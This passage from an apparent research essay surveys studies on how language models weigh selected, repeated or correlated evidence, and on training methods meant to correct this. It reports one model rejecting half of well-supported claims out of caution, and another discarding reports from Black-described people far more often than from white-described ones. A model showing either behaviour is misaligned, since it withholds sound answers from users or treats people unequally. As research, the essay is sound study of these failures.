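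Related papers often fall between these extremes. Suppose two teams analyse the same trial, which comes out favourable with probability 0.75 if the treatment works and 0.25 if it does not. Each team independently reads the trial correctly nine times in ten. Either paper alone is still favourable with probability 0.7 or 0.3, but the chances that both are favourable are:

if the treatment works: 0.75 × 0.9² + 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.61

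if it does not: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21

The likelihood ratio is 2.9 and the probability is 74%. The second paper adds only four percentage points because it only makes a misreading of the trial less likely. More papers on this trial could never raise the ratio above 3, the ratio for the trial result itself. Five papers on this trial would give 75%, compared with 98.6% for five papers on separate trials.

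### Models that do the arithmetic

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models 2,976 problems of this kind. In each problem, two sources each made three reports about a hidden fact, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source ranged from 0, where their errors were independent, to 1, where the reports were copies of each other. The prompt stated every number needed to work out the answer.

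Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability to within a tenth of a percentage point on all but three of their combined answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to sources whose three reports agreed. The table shows how many independent reports such a source was worth:

| Correlation between the reports | Correct worth | Worth to Claude Haiku 5.5 | Worth if each source counts once |
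|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1 |

The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, made the opposite mistake. In more than half of its answers, it just repeated the probability it had been given before the reports. Model size may not be the only reason for these failures, since Haiku and Luna ran with extended thinking off, while Opus and Sol could reason before answering. In a later run, a different answer format cut Haiku's output from about 189 tokens to 15, and its correct answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

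The last column of the table represents a common remedy, telling the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly and became less accurate whenever the later reports held any new information. With independent reports, the instruction raised their Brier scores by 0.044, compared with a perfect reasoner's score of 0.133. It made Haiku less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. An instruction to discount every hand-picked set of studies would have the same weakness.

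Users seldom supply correlations. When the researchers withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence in words, at one of four levels, Opus matched the exact answer on 319 of 998 problems and Sol on 435. Nobody could work out the exact answer from a verbal description, so these lower scores are weak evidence about the models' ability. At the level corresponding to a correlation of 0.3, Opus valued an agreeing source at 1.86 reports, close to the correct 1.70.

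*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows a similar limit. When reasoning models saw how many observations lay behind each piece of evidence, they nearly always added the counts and calculated one overall proportion. When a source gave only a rate, the models had to make assumptions about the source, and three models each assumed something different.

### Recognising a shared origin without using it

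Those problems made it clear that the answer depended on how the reports were related. With ordinary questions, a model has to raise the issue unprompted. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with invented facts, such as the founding of a town called Veramoor in 1204. Five web pages gave the date, but their citations all led back to an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven of the twelve models presented such claims as established in 29% to 96% of cases, while the other five did so in at most 5%.

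The low rates could have come from the forum post's own admission. To check, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of cases in neutral language, changing only two citations so that the pages rested on either one origin or two independent ones. In separate requests, they asked the models to trace the citations. The results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Called the claim established, one origin | Called it established, two origins | Traced the single origin correctly |
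|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% | 100% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 100% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini couldn't trace the citations at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually could, but doing so didn't change its answers. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers substantially, and Opus was so cautious that it rejected half of the well-supported claims.

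An explicit verdict was much better at getting models to reject claims than the facts behind it. When one of the pages carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims. On 30 of the forum-post cases, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 22 after the researchers gave it a map of the citations, but none after they gave it the conclusion. This fits the earlier finding that models use a stated answer more readily than a fact whose consequences they must work out, and "I picked these five from twenty" is such a fact.

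A source's track record can go unused in the same way. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, described two sources that disagreed, one right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. Then they swapped the two records. Nothing else separated the sources, so a reader should side with whichever had the better record. Six models identified that source at least 98% of the time, but the swap changed their choices by very different amounts:

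| Model | Change in choices after the swap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 |

Because the models had to choose a side, even a slight preference could produce a complete reversal, so GPT-6 Sol's score doesn't show that it weighs records accurately. Qwen's score of zero is more informative, because Qwen could name the better source almost every time. A model that ignores one kind of information may still use another. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations.

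Zhang and colleagues then tried to get two older Qwen models of the same size to use the records. Restating the facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in the other. With those facts in an organised list, adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both. The rule contained no new facts about the case, so these models could already use the records. The rule barely changed how a smaller Qwen model used them.

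*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found an even wider gap between checking an answer and using the result. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve openly available models proposed answers to various problems, and in separate requests asked whether those answers were valid. In logic puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked to check them.

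### Repetition and packaging

Small models can treat a repeated report as new evidence even when it is labelled as a copy. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about four billion parameters to estimate probabilities from reports marked as either new observations or relays of old ones. After eight relays of one observation, the models' log-odds had drifted by about 1.0 and 1.1, although the relays added no evidence. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by about three. A different training method that penalised changes in response to relays cut the drift by about 90% and left the response to new observations much the same. This suggests that even small models can learn the distinction, at least in a controlled task.

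Dividing a text into separate records can also change how much it influences a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. The words and their order were the same, but splitting them raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A user who uploads a trial report as five files might therefore get a more confident answer than one who uploads it whole.

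Part of that effect came from the extra headings and labels. When Liu and colleagues kept these the same, the effects were smaller, and in a test with invented products they sometimes reversed. Repetition alone had a more consistent effect, as it did in GroupQA. Four copies of one record moved the choices of six models by 9 to 52 points.

Kawada and Kellis report that a second message supporting the same answer moved models less than the first did. Their theory predicts the same shortfall when the two messages are independent and the second deserves full weight, so this result doesn't show that models allow for repetition. Showing that a model allows for a shared source would require finding that it discounts copies more than independent reports.

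### What a label does

Models respond to labels for where a claim came from, though not always sensibly. In arithmetic problems, nine models accepted a wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", typically by 18 percentage points. That is reasonable if the user did use a calculator, but Kawada and Kellis point out that anyone who can write the text can add the label. Similarly, a user can say that five studies are a random sample when they aren't, and a model can at most allow for that possibility.

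Other labels identify an organisation or a person. Jiao and colleagues summarise work by Khan and colleagues (2026) as showing that models have hidden preferences for some sources over others, which affect their output regardless of the content. According to Liu and colleagues, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a claim could reverse 13 open models' preference for the more credible source.

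The effect of a label also depends on the argument beneath it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered study in which models rated the strength of fixed political texts attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol's average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, included these:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
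|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores. One explanation is that the model treated an anti-war group as an unlikely source of the security argument and rated the argument itself lower as a result. Some of the written assessments support this explanation, although they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores.

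Loi argues that it would be a mistake to ignore sources entirely. A reader can check every step of a mathematical proof, whatever its source, but a reported result is testimony that the reader can't check directly, so it matters who is reporting it and why. For example, if a manufacturer's website lists an unfavourable trial, the reader has some reason to trust the rest of the list. The quality of each study is a separate question from whether the set is representative. A model that gives a lower rating to five sound papers because a user picked them makes the same mistake as one that marks down an argument because of where it came from.

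In an earlier, exploratory set of 26 conversations, eight produced identical ratings whatever the label. Loi says that the records don't show why the ratings stayed the same, so we can't conclude that the models had recognised a test and hidden their source preferences. In two conversations with no source effect, the model said that an argument should be judged on its reasoning and evidence. After another conversation, in which its ratings had varied widely, the same model said that it was important to consider the source.

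### The two-urn game

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with a known right answer, which can show how far a model should trust a source it knows little about. There are two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Someone draws a chip from one of them, and the model must judge which one. The model sees one chip itself and hears about another from a reporter whose word it can't check.

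Let p be the share of red chips in the red urn and of blue chips in the blue urn, and let q be the probability that the reporter names the right colour. A report of "red" can be a red chip named correctly or a blue one named wrongly, so its likelihood ratio in favour of the red urn is:

[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] ÷ [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

Suppose one urn holds 80% red chips and the other 20%, and both are equally likely at the start. If the model sees a red chip itself, the likelihood ratio is 4 (0.8/0.2) and the probability of the mostly red urn rises to 80%. If a reporter who is right 80% of the time says the chip is red, the ratio is about 2.1 (0.68/0.32) and the probability rises to only 68%. A reporter who is right half the time provides no information, because the ratio is 1.

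Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The reporters were right 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate this rate, q, from a short description such as "another participant" or "a Black male professor". Many answers put q at exactly 50%, and almost none fell between 50% and 60%. So models seem to decide first whether to assess a reporter at all, and when they don't, they discard the report. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 73% of sessions and Claude Opus 5 in none.

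The usual reason for a q of 50% was that the reporter had no track record. A q of 50% is a strong claim, even though it sounds neutral, because it means that the reporter does no better than a coin toss. GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, treated reports from Black-described people as worthless 46% of the time, compared with 9% for white-described people. When it did assess the reporters, it rated the Black-described ones as slightly more reliable. It often wrote in its explanations that it was not using race. The model seems to have learned a norm against judging people by race, which it follows by discarding their reports.

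A general warning made the problem worse. Arnold and colleagues told Luna, at a low reasoning setting, that the reports "are not always accurate". Among the reporters it still assessed, its average trust fell only from 83% to 77%. But the share of reports it treated as worthless rose from 34% to 72% for people described as Black and from 13% to 37% for people described as white. When told to ignore the description, it discarded 63% to 93% of reports, depending on the group. The researchers tested both instructions only on Luna at this setting, so other models may react differently.

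Telling models whether each report was true worked better. In a longer version, the same reporter spoke in twelve rounds, and the model earned points for estimating the reporter's reliability accurately. When the model never learned whether a report was true, scoring made three of the five configurations discard more reports and made Haiku discard fewer. When it saw the actual chip after each round, models that started out distrustful ended with reliability estimates of 74% to 80%, close to the true 80%, and the racial gap nearly disappeared. In Jin and colleagues' number game, human readers also improved only when they learned the truth after each round. A user who uploads five studies once can't provide that feedback.

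If a warning about selective evidence has the same effect, a model told that "these papers may be biased" could discard them and return to 50%. That would be close to the right answer of 57% if the user picked the five papers from twenty, but a serious error if the user picked them from ten, where the right answer is 86%, or drew them at random.

### Ability, information or a norm

A model that gives selected evidence too much weight may lack the ability to work out the discount, may lack the information it needs, or may have learned not to judge its sources. The experiments on tracing and track records add a fourth possibility, that the model has what it needs and doesn't apply it. The table shows what each would predict, in its pure form, for five favourable studies. It assumes that the prompt gives the usual 0.7 and 0.3 chances and starts from even odds:

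| Obstacle | User picked the five from twenty | Software picked the five from twenty | User picked them, and the prompt says to allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | 99% | 99% | Wrong by an unpredictable amount |
| Missing information | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Knowledge not applied | 99% | 99% | 57% |
| Norm against judging people | 99% | 57% | 57%, if the instruction overrides the norm |

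Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the behavior of the strongest current models, at least on a problem this simple, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved harder ones almost perfectly. It remains a plausible explanation for small models and for models that answer without reasoning first.

The evidence for a norm comes mainly from descriptions of people, especially by race, and may not extend to a user's choice of documents. Software has no feelings or protected traits, so a model held back only by such a norm should freely discount evidence that software selected. The models in Usman's experiment barely reacted when told that a ranking system had selected the posts. That result fits a lack of ability or a failure to apply knowledge better than it fits a norm, though it comes from small open models.

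In an ordinary upload, the first obstacle is missing information about how the user found the studies, and a model with no other obstacle should ask for it. If the user explains and the model's confidence doesn't change, a strong model has most likely failed to apply its knowledge. Shao and colleagues asked for a probability and described the dependence in full, whereas a user who asks "Does this treatment work?" leaves the model to recognize that the selection matters.

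## What training might change

If strong models can work out how much to discount selected evidence but don't do it, more training might fix that. Earlier training may also be part of the cause, because a model learns from the examples its developers give it how far to trust documents.

### How training data sets the balance

A model does best in training when the probability it gives an answer matches how often that answer is right in examples that look the same. If the supplied passage contains the right answer in 95% of the examples, a model with no other information should learn to give the passage's answer a probability of about 95%. The T5 models that Longpre and colleagues trained behaved roughly like this.

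A newer experiment, in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), directly varied the share of wrong passages used in training. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the questions took several steps of reasoning. Before training, it answered 13.5% of the questions correctly when the passage was wrong. This rose to 14.3% after training with 1% wrong passages, 20.0% with 25%, and 26.9% with 50%. Accuracy with right passages also rose, from 73.6% at the lowest share of wrong passages to 77.6% at the highest.

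*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that adding more context to training examples made Qwen3 models more accurate when they later had supporting context, but generally less accurate when the context was missing or wrong. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions covered health, economics, law and psychology.

Other kinds of training example make models rely more on memory. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues (2024) found this effect after training models on many questions whose answers they already knew. How common a fact is also matters. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) suggested that a model can store common items in its weights, while rare ones train it to learn from context. Jeripity Venkata describes a similar result from Chen and colleagues (2025), whose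 models relied on their own knowledge for facts they were confident about and on the context for new ones, which would include facts about an obscure treatment.

None of this work varied how true documents were selected, so this explanation is a hypothesis. In an ordinary training example, the developer pairs a question with documents that support the correct answer, so documents that all agree are almost always right. The prompt rarely includes information about how they were chosen, and even when it does, the correct answer doesn't depend on it. A model trained on such examples can ignore this information without giving worse answers, and would learn to take five favourable studies at face value whoever picked them.

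Some evidence counts against this explanation. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three popular instruction-training datasets depend on supplied context, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Ordinary training text also contains a great deal about cherry-picking, so the hypothesis could explain why a model doesn't consider selection by default, but not why it would be unable to.

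### Training models to doubt false documents

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to compare its own knowledge with a document before trusting either. Their method creates pairs of arguments for the model to learn from:

1. The model answers a question from memory.
2. The researchers tell it which source is right, its memory or the document, and ask it to explain why. This produces the preferred argument.
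3. They then tell it the opposite, which is a lie, and ask for another explanation. This produces the rejected argument.
4. Training makes the preferred argument more probable and the rejected one less so.

They tested every question with a true context and a false one. The table gives accuracy averaged over six datasets, and includes a prompt that only warned the model that the context might be wrong and placed the context after the question:

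| Model and method | True context | False context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, warning prompt | 86.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary prompt | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, warning prompt | 91.6% | 46.2% |

Llama could answer only 47.4% of the questions without a document, so 42.3% is close to the most it could achieve when the document is false. But training lowered its accuracy with true documents by nine points. Training gives better results than the ordinary prompt only if fewer than about 77% of documents are true, and most users' uploads are probably more reliable than that.

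The method addresses false documents and would do little when the documents are accurate but unrepresentative. In one example, a document said that Richard Daley had been mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. The trained model correctly answered Chicago and said that the document was deceptive. If a user instead supplied a misleading selection of five accurate studies of a treatment, the model could not fairly call the studies deceptive, and if it knew nothing else about the treatment, it could not use its own knowledge to correct the overall impression they gave.

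Knowledgeable-R1, the main method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, uses reinforcement learning to teach a similar choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a weakness here. If the model nearly always follows the passage, it rarely produces an answer from memory, so training has few such answers to reward. Knowledgeable-R1 supplies them:

1. The model writes some answers with the passage and some without it.
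2. Each answer scores according to whether it matches the correct one.
3. Software calculates how probable the answers from memory would be if the passage were in the prompt.
4. Training compares the scores of both groups and makes the better answers more probable when the passage is present.
5. When an answer from memory scores worse, training reduces the penalty, so that the model keeps memory as a fallback.

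Half the passages in the training data were wrong. On the questions that took several steps, accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, right passage | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passage | Llama-3.1-8B, right passage | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7% | 13.5% | 64.9% | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 72.0% | 24.9% | 72.9% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 41.6% |
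| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 55.4% |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, Knowledgeable-R1 scores a few points lower when the passage is right and much higher when it is wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher unless more than about 87% of passages are right for Qwen, or 76% for Llama. Developers can adjust this balance. On another set of questions, doubling the weight of the answers written with the passage raised Qwen's accuracy on right passages from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowered it on wrong ones from 37.3% to 32.7%.

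Oddly, after this training, Qwen answered more of the wrong-passage questions correctly when given the wrong passage (43.9%) than when given no passage (36.7%). The passages may have contained useful facts alongside the false ones. The model might also have learned to recognise how this benchmark alters its passages, a skill that wouldn't carry over to real documents.

The paper argues that Knowledgeable-R1 teaches a model to judge reliability, not just the share of wrong passages in the training data, because it still beat ordinary reinforcement learning when only 1% were wrong. But the lead was small, at 17.3% to 14.3% accuracy on wrong passages. The share clearly matters a lot, since Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy rose to 43.9% when half the training passages were wrong.

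Like the method of Huang and colleagues, Knowledgeable-R1 addresses false documents. Its reward depends on the final answer, and the model's only alternative to trusting the passage is to rely on its own memory. A reader given five favourable studies picked from twenty needs a third option, which is to accept all five as accurate and still be unsure whether the treatment works.

### Training on an ideal reasoner's answers

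Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants. The models recommend flights to a simulated user whose preferences are hidden. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

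They made two versions of the training data. One showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other showed the Bayesian program, which recommended whichever flight looked best on the evidence so far and was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in the final round, including on two tasks that it had not trained on:

| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
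|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The program itself reached 81% on flights, where random guessing would give 33%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers.

Training a model on the program's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training it on the correct answers. In the first round, nobody could know which flight the user wants, so the model has no way to infer the correct answer. The program's guess follows from information the model also has, so the model can learn the reasoning that leads to it.

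Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the Gemma model trained on the program's guesses with the one trained on correct answers. The first agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the second 69%. The first model's mistakes were also more sensible, since it more often favoured the program's second choice over the program's last. Simple classifiers could extract estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, and the estimates were more accurate in the model trained on the guesses. Transferring those estimates into the other model closed part of the gap between them. Training on the guesses therefore seems to have taught the model to form a belief and use it, which is more likely to help on a new task than memorised answers about flights.

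Bayesian teaching trains a model to infer the reason for a person's choice, which a reader of a curated set also has to do, but it doesn't address false documents or misleading sets. Simulated users always choose the flight they like best, while real people are less consistent. When Qiu and colleagues tried the models with human users, accuracy was much lower, even for the Bayesian program. The trained models did better than the program with human users, so they had not simply copied its assumption that users are perfectly consistent.

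### Training models to look for contrary evidence

A model with a search tool also decides what evidence to collect. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used a classic psychology puzzle to test how well models do this. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to find out what the rule is. Suppose the rule is just "going up". A model that guesses "even numbers going up" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will get "yes" every time and never discover its mistake. Most of the triples that models proposed fit their current guess in this way.

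One remedy was a prompt telling the model to pick a property of its last triple and try a triple with the opposite property. Another asked it to keep track of two rules, the hidden one and its reverse. Across six models that reason before answering, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Results were mixed for models that answer directly.

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen models to behave this way without the prompt. They recorded the triples that a model proposed when told to think in opposites, then trained it to propose the same ones when given the ordinary instructions. The trained models did about as well as the prompted ones. They also got better at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, although prompting worked better there. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% within six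 attempts, up from 33%. The 32-billion-parameter model's improvement was too small to be statistically clear.

This training does not address false documents or misleading sets that a user has already put together. It could help a model with a search tool find the studies a user left out, but Jhaveri and colleagues did not test literature searches.

### Training on sets with a known selection rule

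None of these four methods includes the kind of example that the hypothesis about training says is missing, in which the same documents call for different answers because of how someone chose them. The nearest relative is the earlier experiment that trained small models to tell new observations from relayed ones. Researchers could create examples for selection as follows:

1. Invent a treatment and decide at random, with even odds, whether it works.
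2. Generate twenty study results, with the usual 0.7 and 0.3 chances of being favourable.
3. Choose a selection rule at random from a list, such as drawing five studies by lot or picking five favourable ones.
4. Apply the rule, have a language model write the chosen studies up as papers, and add a user's message that may or may not mention the rule.
5. Calculate the probability that the treatment works, and the probability that the user chose studies for their results, given everything the message and papers reveal.

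Suppose 90% of the simulated users draw five studies at random, while the other 10% pick five favourable ones whenever there are enough. In one example, an invented migraine drug called tolverin doesn't work, but seven of its twenty studies are favourable by chance. The user is one of the 10%, uploads five of those seven and asks, "Does tolverin work?"

The model should answer 76%, the figure found earlier for this mixture of users, even though the true answer here is "no". This is because the treatment works in 76% of the training examples that look like this one. Training only on the true answers could eventually teach the model the same figure, but it would have to average many examples with identical evidence and opposite answers. Training on the calculated probability, as in Bayesian teaching, gives the model that figure directly.

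The training also has to reward flagging when it is useful. Suppose the model loses 3 points for a missed flag and 1 point for a needless one. The probability that this user picked the studies is 53%, so the model loses an average of 0.53 × 3, or about 1.6 points, if it stays silent and 0.47 × 1, or about 0.5 points, if it flags. With these penalties, it should flag whenever the probability of picking is above 25%, as it is here. If only 1% of simulated users picked their studies, the probability that this user did would be 9%, and the model should not flag.

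The same five papers can then appear with other messages:

| User's message | Probability that tolverin works | Should the model flag? |
|---|---|---|
| "Does tolverin work?" | 76% | Yes |
| "I drew these five by lot from the twenty trials." | 98.6% | No |
| "I kept the five trials run in Europe, out of twenty." | 98.6% | No |
| "I kept five of the trials that found a benefit, out of twenty." | 57% | Yes |
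| "Nine of the twenty trials found a benefit. Here are five of those." | 16% | Yes |

The European trials serve the same purpose as the five most recent studies in the earlier test, and the figure assumes that a trial's location is unrelated to its result. In the last row, every uploaded paper is favourable, but according to the message, eleven trials were not. Nine favourable trials and eleven unfavourable ones make it more likely that the drug doesn't work.

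The answer in the first row depends on what share of simulated users pick their studies, and nobody knows the share among real users. If a developer included too many pickers, the model would learn to discount the studies any user provides, much as the share of wrong passages affected Knowledgeable-R1. The answers in the other rows don't depend on this share, so it is safer to start with examples that state the selection rule.

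A model might also learn the numbers without learning the reasoning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) gives a small example from translation. A model trained only with closely related examples in its context copied one of them word for word when given an unrelated sentence, while a model trained on a mixture translated the sentence. To avoid similar shortcuts, researchers should vary the number of studies and the chance of a favourable result, and hold back some selection rules for testing. They should also test the model on real literatures with known gaps, such as the antidepressant trials.

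*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) describes another check, which doesn't require knowing which treatments work. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If the reasoner expected the next document to make it more confident, it should already be more confident. The score measures how strongly a model's starting belief predicts the change that follows. A positive score means the model tends to move further towards what it already believed, and the paper reports positive scores across many models and types of question.

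Their score wouldn't detect the error with the five studies, however, because every treatment in the example starts at 50%, so the starting belief can't predict anything. The average change in belief would show it. If every user picks from twenty studies, 88% of treatments have at least five favourable studies to upload. A model that answers 98.6% for all of those treatments would have an average belief of at least 87% afterwards, although only half the treatments work. A model that answers 57% for them, and nearly 0% when a user can't find five favourable studies, would still average 50%.

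### Prompts, questions and searches

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes far less work than new training, and it can be nearly as effective against false documents. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a warning that raised its accuracy by 36 points when the context was false and lowered it by less than two points when the context was true. Telling a model to use its own knowledge works best when it has relevant knowledge. When Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this instruction, the model followed a false sentence 11.8% of the time on obscure subjects and never on the most famous ones.

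Warnings about selection have done less well. The models Usman tested barely reacted to one, and the general warning that Arnold and colleagues tried made a model discard reports. Asking for critical thinking may not be enough either, since He and colleagues found that models still reinforced their starting beliefs when prompted to challenge them. A more specific prompt might have the model consider how the documents could have been chosen, and how likely the same set would be if the claim were false. The rule for weighing evidence was an instruction of this type, and it helped two Qwen models use track records. But it concerned sources that disagreed, so its success may not carry over to a one-sided set.

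The model can also ask the user how they found the papers. Suppose a correct "yes" earns 1 point, a wrong "yes" loses 4 and declining scores 0. With the tolverin papers and no account of their origin, the model should decline, because "yes" has a 76% chance of being correct, below the 80% needed. If it asks and the user answers honestly, it will learn 47% of the time that the user drew the studies at random, and can then say "yes" with 98.6% confidence. Asking raises its average score from 0 to 0.43. Asking helps less when the user doesn't know how the papers were chosen, for example because they copied the list from a website.

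A search could find the missing studies without relying on the user's memory, but searching only for contrary studies creates a new selection problem. Even if tolverin works, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the other fifteen trials was unfavourable, and if it doesn't work, this is practically certain. Finding one unfavourable trial is therefore almost no evidence about whether the drug works, yet a single opposing document has often been enough to reverse a model's answer. The model would do better to search for every trial of tolverin, whatever the result, and count the favourable and unfavourable ones.
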